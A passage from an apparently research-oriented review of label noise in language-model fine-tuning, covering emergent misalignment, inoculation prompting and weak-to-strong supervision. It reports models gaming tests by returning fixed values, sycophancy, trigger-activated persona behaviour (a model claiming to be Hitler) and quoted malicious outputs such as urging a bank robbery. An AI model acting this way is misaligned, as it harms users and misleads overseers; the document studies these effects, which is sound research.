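Every training label was wrong in the same way. If the secure-code model gave almost no misaligned answers in either condition, then the insecure code caused nearly all of them, and it raised their rate about three times as much on questions that resembled the training data as on questions that did not. The smaller effect on unrelated questions is still alarming because one would not expect insecure code to affect them at all.

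### Bad advice on health, cars and mathematics

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and three answers to each: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. The researchers trained a separate model on each set of answers and tested it on 44 prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

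Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and the correct ones did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, perhaps because models trained on obvious errors often gave absurd replies, which the grader classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour.

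Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. In their account, training on bad answers strengthens the malicious characters, because they would plausibly give such answers, and the model then shows those characters' other habits too. This would explain how wrong answers in one subject can affect the model's behaviour in subjects that share no vocabulary with it.

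The team also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned. The earlier studies of wrong answer keys tested only accuracy, so they could not have detected such a change. However, this grader consistently favoured wrong answers, whereas a faulty answer key usually rewards some right ones.

### How much bad data it takes

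Few real datasets contain only wrong answers. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples from code, finance, health or law, of which 10 to 90% had wrong answers. They tested each model on about 100 questions from its own subject and on unrelated questions. The table shows results for obviously wrong answers in three of the subjects. "Bad" means a judge model rated the answer poor or dangerous, and "evil" means it scored the answer to an unrelated question 4 or 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

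| Wrong answers in training | Code, bad | Finance, bad | Finance, evil on other topics | Law, bad | Law, evil on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 9.5% | 41% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 22.5% | 90% | 29.7% |

In Ouyang and colleagues' table, a model trained on 10% wrong answers is about as safe as the original model, although the paper's conclusion warns of a dramatic drop in both performance and safety at that level. The share of answers that the judge called excellent did fall, from 89% to 16% in finance and from 92% to 42% in health. The errors probably didn't cause this drop, because the shares were about the same for models trained on 25% wrong answers, at 14% and 44%. Fine-tuning on any answers in the style of the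 training data, including correct ones, may have had the same effect, but Ouyang and colleagues did not test this by training a model on correct answers alone.

The harm was consistently larger in the training subject than outside it. When the training subject was finance, half the data had to be wrong before bad answers appeared in finance, and three quarters before evil answers appeared in other subjects. The two columns use different scales, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't measure any extra harm from noise outside the training subject, but there is no evidence of extra harm in either column.

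Some of the failures on unrelated questions look more careless than malicious. The finance model trained on 90% wrong answers told one user to pour water on burning oil and told another that scuba diving needs no training. It may simply have learned to give bad advice about finance and then done the same on other subjects.

Wang and colleagues also trained on mixtures of right and wrong answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong in health, but only at 75% in code. Ouyang and colleagues found no evil answers from their code models even at 90%. Their test was less sensitive because they set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always give its most probable answer. A model that gives a malicious answer one time in ten at a higher temperature could pass this test. The 2.3% in the table also matches one evil answer out of 44, so a lower rate would probably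 have shown up as zero. The two studies can't be compared on health, because Ouyang and colleagues' paper prints the finance results again where the health results should be.

A model can change internally while its misalignment score stays at zero. In Wang and colleagues' data mixtures, the feature linked to malicious characters became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero at that level.

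### Mixtures in which the prompt gives the bad answers away

Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead of secure code. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When a system prompt told the model to write its answer inside a Python template, 22.3% of its answers to the same questions were misaligned with 20% insecure code, and 25.0% with 90%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 31.2% and 43.3%, respectively.

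The team also tested a mixture in which all the examples had the same form. They trained GPT-4o on recipes. 20% were for fish and contained something poisonous, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

| Study | Bad answers | Other training data | Test questions | Smallest share of bad data with misalignment |
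|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Unrelated | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | Unrelated | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Obviously wrong financial or legal advice | Correct advice | Unrelated | 75% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Helpful conversations | Unrelated | Almost none up to 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Helpful conversations | Unrelated, in a coding template | 5% |

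These thresholds differ partly because the prompt predicts the quality of the answer in some datasets but not in others. If good and bad health answers follow the same kinds of question, a model can't tell from the question which to expect, so any change affects its answers to all such questions. If only coding requests have bad answers, the model can behave badly on anything that looks like code and well everywhere else. In that case, as with preference labels, the overall noise rate is a poor guide to the harm, and a developer would need to test the model on prompts that resemble the ones with bad answers.

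Further training on good data has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in the insecure-code model to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with a similar number of correct health answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained their version on 10,000 helpful conversations. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 0.41% of its answers in the coding template were misaligned. This small remainder came from two of the eight questions.

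### Scattered mistakes and consistent harm

The wrong answers in these experiments are much more uniform than ordinary errors. Nearly all the bad answers in the table above err towards harm, whereas a tired annotator who gets one health question in ten wrong will sometimes be too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough.

Random errors largely cancel out, as they do in preference labels, but errors that all lean towards harm add up. The explanation in terms of characters also predicts that the two kinds of error will have different effects, because occasional slips fit a careful but fallible adviser better than a malicious one.

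Wang and colleagues compared obvious with subtle errors at equal rates, but they had asked GPT-4o to make both kinds of answer wrong. A stronger experiment would start from one set of correct answers and replace the same share of them, say a quarter, with either honest mistakes from human experts or deliberately harmful advice.

Some evidence suggests that training on wrong or odd answers can cause misalignment even when the answers are harmless. In the OpenAI experiments, a model trained on wrong but harmless mathematics answers became misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also caused some misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. Because the unusual answers were consistently odd, this result doesn't show that scattered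 mistakes would have the same effect.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used errors closer to natural ones. They trained models on chemistry questions from a public website, paired with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answer to each. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Only that difference can be attributed to bad answers, and even this is uncertain, because people may downvote an answer for being rude or off-topic as well as for being wrong.

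The misalignment from the upvoted answers needs another explanation. Wang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless human-written data. Fine-tuning may erase some of a model's earlier safety training whether or not the new answers are right. Studies of noise therefore need a control model trained on correct answers from the same source.

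### Twelve open models and early stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein used such a control. They trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code, and measured how much worse the versions trained on insecure code behaved. This difference separates the effect of the bad answers outside the training domain from the general effects of fine-tuning.

One test had 240 unfinished sentences, and a judge model scored every completion from 0 to 10. The sentences included "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun.

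The researchers trained each model twice, with different random seeds. The insecure version was significantly worse with both seeds for only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Three others showed the effect with one seed, and seven showed it with neither. Larger models tended to be more affected (correlation 0.67), but models above 200 billion parameters account for most of that relationship. GPT-4o also showed the effect, confirming the original result, but a developer who fine-tunes a small model on flawed code may never see it.

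Schreiber and Goldstein then looked at models saved at intervals during training to find the last one that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. The first DeepSeek-V3.1 run reached this point at step 8 of 40, when it had learned 93% of the task. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. With GPT-4o, they couldn't save models partway through, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

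The models in the study were learning to write insecure code, so the study doesn't show whether a model trained on a dataset with accidental errors would learn from the correct examples before misalignment begins, which is what a developer with such a dataset wants. A model can also appear safe because the test was too small to detect a slight change. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

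Early stopping did not work for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 did significantly worse on the same test, and none could keep 90% of the skill without becoming misaligned. On average, misalignment began when a model had learned only 39% of the task. The damage was greater than with insecure code, even though reckless medical advice is closer to the test's questions about harm and safety. Overtraining is therefore a reasonable explanation of misalignment from insecure code, but a poor one for medical advice.

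Zhang and colleagues found that models generally became more misaligned as they fitted the bad data better, measured by lower training loss. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the data equally well but left the model less misaligned. The apparent differences between schedules shrank as they added test questions, and they found that none was clearly better.

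The two studies can both be right. Scores on a test of coding skill level off early, while the training loss keeps falling as the model learns finer details of the answers. Stopping when the scores level off keeps the skill and avoids the misalignment that develops later. Financial advice may also be more like medical advice than like code, with the model becoming misaligned at about the same time as it learns the task.

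Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a misaligned model reverts to how it behaved after pretraining. For each question, they compared the harmlessness of its answers with that of the pretrained model's answers. The correlation averaged 0.30 on the two larger question sets, so the pretrained model's scores account for about 9% of the variation between questions. Lost safety training may contribute, but most of the pattern must come from something else.

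### Harm from correct answers

A model's behaviour on unrelated questions can get worse even when its training data contain no bad answers. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting. One dataset covered farmers choosing breeding animals by sex, and another covered researchers preserving and sharing their data. The test questions covered settings where the same behaviour was wrong, such as choosing employees by gender or keeping the private data of an app's users.

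Training on the farming examples raised the share of misaligned answers about gender equality from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. Training on the research-data examples raised the share of misaligned answers about privacy from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. No model exceeded 2% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment, so a developer who used only those questions would have missed the problem.

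These rates are probably higher than ordinary use would produce, because a language model wrote each test question to match a training example. Rewording the questions lowered the rates but left them well above their starting level. Adding examples of good answers about privacy reliably helped, but adding general safety data did not, even when there was four times as much of it as training data.

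The noise rate here was close to zero because the researchers had removed the few training answers that a judge found misaligned. All the harm came from applying a sound rule in situations it did not suit.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The result for the control model, whose users had requested insecure code, suggests a way to limit the damage. Two teams developed this method in 2025, both under the name inoculation prompting. Before training, they add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour and leave the answers unchanged. They remove the instruction when the model is deployed. In the terms of the previous section, this repairs a mismatched pair by changing the question.

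Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method by training a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example. When new questions came without the instruction, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals.

The likely reason is that an instruction makes the answer more probable. Suppose a model gives a flawed line of code a probability of 5%. The loss is 3.0, and training strongly raises the probability of such lines in all contexts. If an instruction to write insecure code raises the probability to 60%, the loss is 0.5, so training does much less to change how the model behaves without the instruction.

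Tan and colleagues trained models with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to prevent emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating on tasks and unusual tastes, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein reported a reduction from about 20% to 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. An instruction of similar length that described code-writing but no flaw did not have this effect, so the wording has to describe the problem.

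Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four other kinds of flawed demonstration. In one test, they trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that returned a fixed value to pass the visible test without solving the problem. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though the training data contained no correct solutions. They think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad examples. Wrong demonstrations can therefore still teach useful skills if the model doesn't also learn to cheat.

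In another of their experiments, restaurant reviews in the training data that mentioned the ambience were always positive, and the rest were neutral or negative. The test data deliberately reversed this. An instruction to give higher scores to reviews about ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the spurious feature. Instructions that named a different feature, such as food, did much worse.

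The method suits systematic errors because the developer has to describe in an instruction what is wrong with the answers, and scattered mistakes have no common description. Small differences in the instruction's wording also matter. In a test of sycophancy, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" that way.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the bad behaviour in the model before training. In four of their tests, how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour correlated with its benefit at 0.57 to 0.90. But a model with safety training may refuse such instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, possibly for this reason, prompts often failed to produce the bad behaviour in experiments on emergent misalignment. After trying ten rewordings, the researchers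 settled on one that asked for a "villainous and wicked advisor".

The largest reported success comes from reinforcement learning at Anthropic, where inoculation cut misalignment from learned cheating by 75 to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues cite this result and add that Anthropic has begun using the method to train its Claude models. In their own experiments, however, misaligned answers could return. They inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code and then gave it harmless system prompts, including one that called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". Some of these prompts brought back misaligned answers, but did not produce them in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

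Another experiment used 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. When the researchers asked the trained model for its name in that format, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained new models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the behaviour when there was no system prompt. When the researchers restored the training instruction, the models said they were Hitler nearly 100% of the time, more often than without inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often triggered the behaviour.

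The method may be safer in Anthropic's training because the models there learn from answers they wrote themselves and write out their reasoning before answering. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false trivia answers. With the instruction restored, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned when it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind the false answers lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

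## Labels from a weaker supervisor in an unfamiliar domain

The bad answers in the last section mostly erred in one direction because researchers chose them that way. Labels can also be wrong in a pattern that nobody planned, when a small model labels the training data for a larger one. Researchers call this weak-to-strong training, and they use it to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model that can't follow a long legal argument will misjudge most answers that depend on one, and the larger model may learn to misjudge them too.

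### The design and its measure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the usual design at OpenAI. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on true labels, and have it label fresh examples.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

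The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 50%. When the supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling, small differences between students produce large differences in PGR. With a supervisor at 79.9% and a ceiling at 80%, a student at 80.2% has a PGR of 300% and one at 79.7% has a PGR of −200%, although the two students differ by five answers in a thousand. This problem has appeared in later papers. In one comparison by Le and colleagues, out of 1,222 pairs, the ceiling ranked just one more correctly than the supervisor did, and a student that beat them both by a little over one percentage point got a PGR of 1,537.5%.

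Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language classification tasks, students nearly always beat their supervisors, and the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. PGR was much lower for reward modeling on ChatGPT's preference data, the task closest to alignment, where it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

A student can outperform its supervisor because it already learned a lot in pretraining, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers an explanation based on what each model has learned. If a student that scores 60% reaches 75% after training on labels from a supervisor that scores 70%, the two had probably learned different things beforehand.

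### Errors that a student can copy

A supervisor's errors depend on the content of the example, so they don't cancel out the way the random flips of preference labels described earlier do. A student trained on unlimited labels from such a supervisor would learn to predict those labels exactly, including the mistakes, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero.

Real students see limited data, but Burns and colleagues still found signs in every task that students copied their supervisors. Students often agreed with their supervisors more frequently than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some of their errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the best point would have increased the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about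 5 points for reward models and 15 for the language tasks, but identifying that point requires true labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the mistakes of smaller models are hard for pretrained models to fit. They also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, including those that contradict the label. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It sometimes hurt performance when the two models were close in size.

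### Two places for the shift

In these experiments, the supervisor's training data, the examples it labelled and the test questions all came from the same distribution. Later, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had the supervisor label unfamiliar data, while Le and colleagues tested the student on unfamiliar data. If A stands for household questions and B for tax questions, the designs compare as follows.

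| Study | Supervisor learns from | Supervisor labels | Student's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | A | A | A |
| Jeon and colleagues | A | B | B |
| Le and colleagues | A | A | B |

In Jeon and colleagues' design, the labels are noisy because the supervisor is labeling an unfamiliar domain. A supervisor that knows only cleaning products makes more mistakes about tax. But the student is trained and tested on tax questions, so the test measures its in-domain accuracy. Only the design in the last row can show whether noise does more damage when the student is tested outside its training domain.

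### A supervisor that doesn't know the data

Jeon and colleagues first tried this with images. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an early image network trained on ordinary photographs. It labelled photographs spoiled by 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and fog, and a stronger network called DINO was trained on those labels. On 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

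The count of 11 averages two versions of the experiment. The student did worse on 6 corruptions when the researchers used AlexNet as it was, and on 14 when they retrained its last layer. The count includes fog, but the published accuracies imply that the student did slightly better on fog in both versions, so the true count may be 10.

The students did slightly worse than their supervisors. In the second version, the largest drop was from 9.6% to 7.8%, for glass blur. The supervisors were also very inaccurate. With impulse noise, one type of corruption, the supervisor labelled 4.0% of images correctly and the student 3.4%, while the same network trained on true labels reached 38%. If the supervisor's errors had been spread evenly over about a thousand classes, each wrong class would have received about 0.1% of the labels and the right one 4%, so a student with enough data could still have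 learned the right one. The student's failure suggests that the errors were concentrated on particular classes, although the student also had limited data.

The preference test used HH-RLHF. The researchers trained 500-million-parameter reward models on its helpfulness pairs, then used them to label harmlessness pairs. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on those labels with DPO. For comparison, they repeated this with reward models trained on harmlessness pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged each model's answers more harmless than those of the same model before DPO.

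| Supervisor's training data | Supervisor | Student, one supervisor | Student, average of three | Student, RAVEN | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 59.8% | 61.4% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 67.0% |
| Harmlessness | 59.8% | 61.5% | 61.4% | 63.6% | 67.0% |

The student with a single supervisor did almost equally well in both rows, even though a supervisor trained on helpfulness might be expected to prefer a full answer to a dangerous request over a refusal. This doesn't show that the shift was harmless, because the students in the first row had three times as many training pairs. The test also had only 1,000 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The PGR values (21.8% and 23.3% with a single supervisor) are hard to interpret, because the paper lists the same supervisor figure and the same ceiling figure in both rows, although the supervisors had learned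 from different data.

### How RAVEN weighs several supervisors

Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, starts from the observation that supervisors that seem equally good on familiar data can differ a lot on unfamiliar data. Their image supervisors, which differed only in their random training seed, scored within about 2 points of one another on familiar data. On wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 6.6 points. A student would do better if its training could identify the more reliable supervisors.

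RAVEN combines the predictions fᵢ(x) of the supervisors into one label,

Σᵢ θᵢ fᵢ(x)

where the weights θᵢ add up to 1. The weights start out equal, and the student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. After this warm-up it trains on everything, and each training step also adjusts the weights to bring the combined label closer to the student's own prediction.

Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 80%. A supervisor that confidently chose A then receives a penalty of −log 0.8, or 0.22, and one that chose B receives a penalty of −log 0.2, or 1.61. Supervisors with lower average penalties over many examples gain weight. In ordinary DPO, a label records only which answer was chosen, so the weights would have no effect on the loss. Jeon and colleagues therefore replace the constant β with the combined probability that the chosen answer is better, and use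 the remaining probability for the rejected answer.

This process uses no true labels, so a supervisor gains weight by agreeing with the student, whether or not it is right. Even so, the most accurate supervisor usually got the highest weight. In their theoretical explanation, Jeon and colleagues assume that the supervisors' combined predictions already resemble those of the best one. If most supervisors made the same mistake, it would count as an easy example in the warm-up, and the student would learn it.

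Much of RAVEN's benefit comes from having several supervisors. On three image datasets with natural shifts, average accuracy was 46.8% with one supervisor, 49.7% with three equally weighted ones and 51.5% with RAVEN. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors with different random seeds may be less diverse than human annotators. When they tried supervisors with different designs or training data, RAVEN still had the highest average accuracy.

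### A student tested on unfamiliar preferences

Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained the supervisor on half of a dataset's training pairs, used it to relabel the other half, and trained the student on the new labels. They then tested the student on the same dataset and on the other two in its category. Repeating this with two model families, Llama (a 1-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student) and Qwen (1.7 and 8 billion), gave 12 in-domain tests and 24 out-of-domain ones.

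They report three measures of gain. The in-domain gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the dataset they learned from, and the out-of-domain gain is the same difference on an unfamiliar dataset. The net transfer score subtracts any in-domain loss from the out-of-domain gain. For example, in a method called SEAM, the strong model writes reasons for each choice and the weak model chooses. One student trained this way was 10.0 points ahead of its supervisor out of domain but 15.7 points behind it in domain, for a net score of −5.7.

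Gains in the training domain did not always transfer. A Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its supervisor by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL. A Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence term gained 1.2 points in domain but lost 0.4 on Anthropic Harmless.

These cases are not typical. On average, students trained on weak labels without any remedy beat their supervisors by 1.2 points in domain and 2.4 points out of domain. Such a student scored below its supervisor in only one of the 24 out-of-domain tests, by 0.04 points. Students lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, but less than their supervisors did.

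### Separating weak labels from shift

A student's lead over its supervisor doesn't measure how much accuracy the student lost by training on weak labels. For comparison, Le and colleagues' appendix gives the accuracy of students of the same size trained on the original labels. The table averages their results.

| Training labels | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.2% | 75.0% |
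| Weak | 79.2% | 73.9% |
| Cost of weak labels | 1.01 points | 1.15 points |

The weak labels lowered accuracy by 0.14 points more out of domain than in domain. As a share of above-chance accuracy, the loss was 3.3% in domain and 4.6% out of domain. Even with the original labels, the shift lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, so most of the students' loss on unfamiliar datasets came from the shift rather than the supervisor's mistakes.

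The extra drop in score out of domain varied widely. It was positive in 13 of the 24 out-of-domain tests, negative in 10 and zero in one, and averaged 1.0 points for Llama and −0.75 for Qwen. The worst Llama result came from the student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. Weak labels lowered its score by 3.6 points in domain and 6.6 out of domain, where it scored 54.4%, not far above guessing. With the same two datasets, the Qwen student lost 6.6 points in domain but gained 1.0 out of domain.

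It isn't clear how much of this spread is due to chance. Le and colleagues say they averaged three runs, but nearly all the accuracies in their table correspond to a whole number of correct test pairs. An average of three runs would do that only about a third of the time, so some of the figures may come from single runs.

The weak labels also could do little harm, because the supervisors ranked 78.0% of pairs correctly in domain, only about 2 points below the students trained on the original labels. The original labels are also noisy, as the audits of HH-RLHF showed. In 5 of the 12 in-domain tests, the student trained on weak labels scored higher than the one trained on the original labels. The supervisor gives each pair a probability instead of a binary label, which may have smoothed out some of the annotators' random errors. A supervisor much less accurate than the original annotators might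 give a different result.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset replaces broadly useful features with ones that fit only that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student as it was before fine-tuning. For every token of the two answers, it compares the hidden states of the two models, which are the lists of numbers that a layer passes on. The training loss becomes

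L = L_preference + λ · D

where D is the average squared difference between the hidden states in the last layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Another method, which the next section covers, protects the hidden states by making the reward model keep generating text.)

ANCHOR had the best out-of-domain accuracy in 11 of 24 tests, counting ties as fractions. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with the other methods, but that total is less decisive than it sounds because ANCHOR's out-of-domain gains are counted twice. The 60 comparisons consist of 12 in-domain gains, 24 out-of-domain gains and 24 net scores, and ANCHOR's net scores equal its out-of-domain gains because no ANCHOR student fell below its supervisor in domain.

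With ANCHOR, average accuracy was 80.4% in domain and 74.8% out of domain. This recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the weak labels, but little of the 5.2 points lost to domain shift. The comparisons include no student trained on the original labels with the same penalty, so they can't show whether ANCHOR corrects for label errors or just improves fine-tuning in general. Simpler ways to limit the training, such as stopping early or using a lower-rank LoRA correction, also helped the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, but less than ANCHOR did.

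The penalty has to be weak. The researchers tried three values of λ, and the smallest worked best on nearly every test, so a still smaller one might do better. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the same weak penalty raised the score on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%.

With Qwen, the same transfer failed. The ANCHOR student beat its supervisor by 0.3 points on HelpSteer3 and also did well on UltraFeedback, but it scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the supervisor's 59.4%. Neither a stronger penalty nor one on the middle layers helped. Weak labels probably weren't the cause, because the student trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also scored below the supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, at 58.4%.

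The two datasets are very different. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the annotation rules also differ. But the Qwen model did better on Anthropic Helpful with SEAM's labels for the same HelpSteer3 pairs, scoring 67.6% there and only 64.2% on HelpSteer3 itself. SEAM draws on the strong model's own judgement, which fitted the unfamiliar dataset better than HelpSteer3's labels did.

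### Choosing which weak labels to believe

A developer can also leave out the labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to estimate the chance that a supervisor's answer is correct. Its input is the supervisor's hidden state at the last token of the answer. That state may contain signs of uncertainty that the answer doesn't show.

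The scorer needs some true labels for training, but they can come from another benchmark. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on MMLU and applied it to five other sets of multiple-choice questions. One supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, answered 52.6% of these questions correctly on average. Of the answers that the scorer rated most likely to be correct, 98% were correct.

The table shows the average accuracy of two students. All the training sets were the same size.

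| Training | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Filtering improved OLMo's results greatly and Qwen's slightly. Training on trusted labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on true labels for five of the eight students, better results for one and worse results for two. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of questions, since trusted labels tend to belong to easier ones. Qwen did nearly as well with a simpler filter, which kept the answers that the supervisor rated most probable after seeing five worked examples.

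The paper measures recovery from the untrained student's accuracy, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's, so the two percentages can't be compared. For the OLMo student trained on random weak labels, recovery is 12% by the paper's measure, but the PGR would be 83% because the student was already far more accurate than the supervisor (43.1%) before training.

In these tests the scorer was applied to a new benchmark, but the student's training and test questions came from the same benchmark. The scorer also had to recognise only one kind of mistake, a wrong answer to a question with a known solution. It worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't test it on preferences, where a scorer would have to learn from somebody's judgements and would take on any bias in them.

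### Labels that stop meaning the same thing

All of these remedies assume that a good label means the same in both domains. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, study what happens when it doesn't. Developers often use an indirect signal as a label, such as a thumbs-up in place of a judgement of quality. Supervision drift occurs when the relation between the input x and the signal y depends on the context c:

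P(y | x, c) ≠ P(y | x, c′)

Users who ask about cleaning products can see whether the stain comes out, so they might give a thumbs-up to correct answers. When they ask about their health, they might give it to reassuring answers instead. A reward model trained on the cleaning questions could predict those ratings perfectly and still predict the health ratings poorly.

The paper's example comes from biology, where researchers can't directly measure how well a gene-silencing tool has worked, so they infer it from changes in gene activity. Shoeibi and colleagues computed a score for this for each gene transcript in a line of human cells, then trained models to predict the score from activity levels. For a linear model, the rank correlation between predicted and computed scores was 0.44 when the training and test data both came from day 2. It was 0.40 when the training data came from a different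 cell line, and 0.01 when the model was trained on day 2 data and tested on day 7 data. More complex models also failed on the later data.

Part of that failure may be built into the design, because the score is the day 7 response minus the day 2 response. A transcript that happens to measure high on day 2 will tend to have a low score, and one that happens to measure high on day 7 will tend to have a high score. The relation between activity and score could therefore change even if nothing biological did. Shoeibi and colleagues report the same pattern with scores they recomputed from outside data. They present the work as a single case study and make no claim about how common such drift is. Without true labels, the study can't show how much accuracy is lost by using indirect ones.

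Their diagnostic could be useful elsewhere, because it needs no true labels either. They checked which features predicted the score in each context. These stayed much the same across cell lines, where the predictions held up, but changed sharply over time, where the predictions failed. Someone with preference labels from two domains could similarly check whether a feature such as answer length predicts the label equally well in both. A large difference would be a warning, but agreement would prove little, since annotators may favour long answers in both domains.

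### Small models' errors and people's errors

Most of these experiments use a small model in place of a human supervisor, and the two may make different kinds of errors. A small model errs mainly because it lacks knowledge or skill, while a person who knows the subject well may still prefer the answer that flatters them, or the longer one when they are tired.

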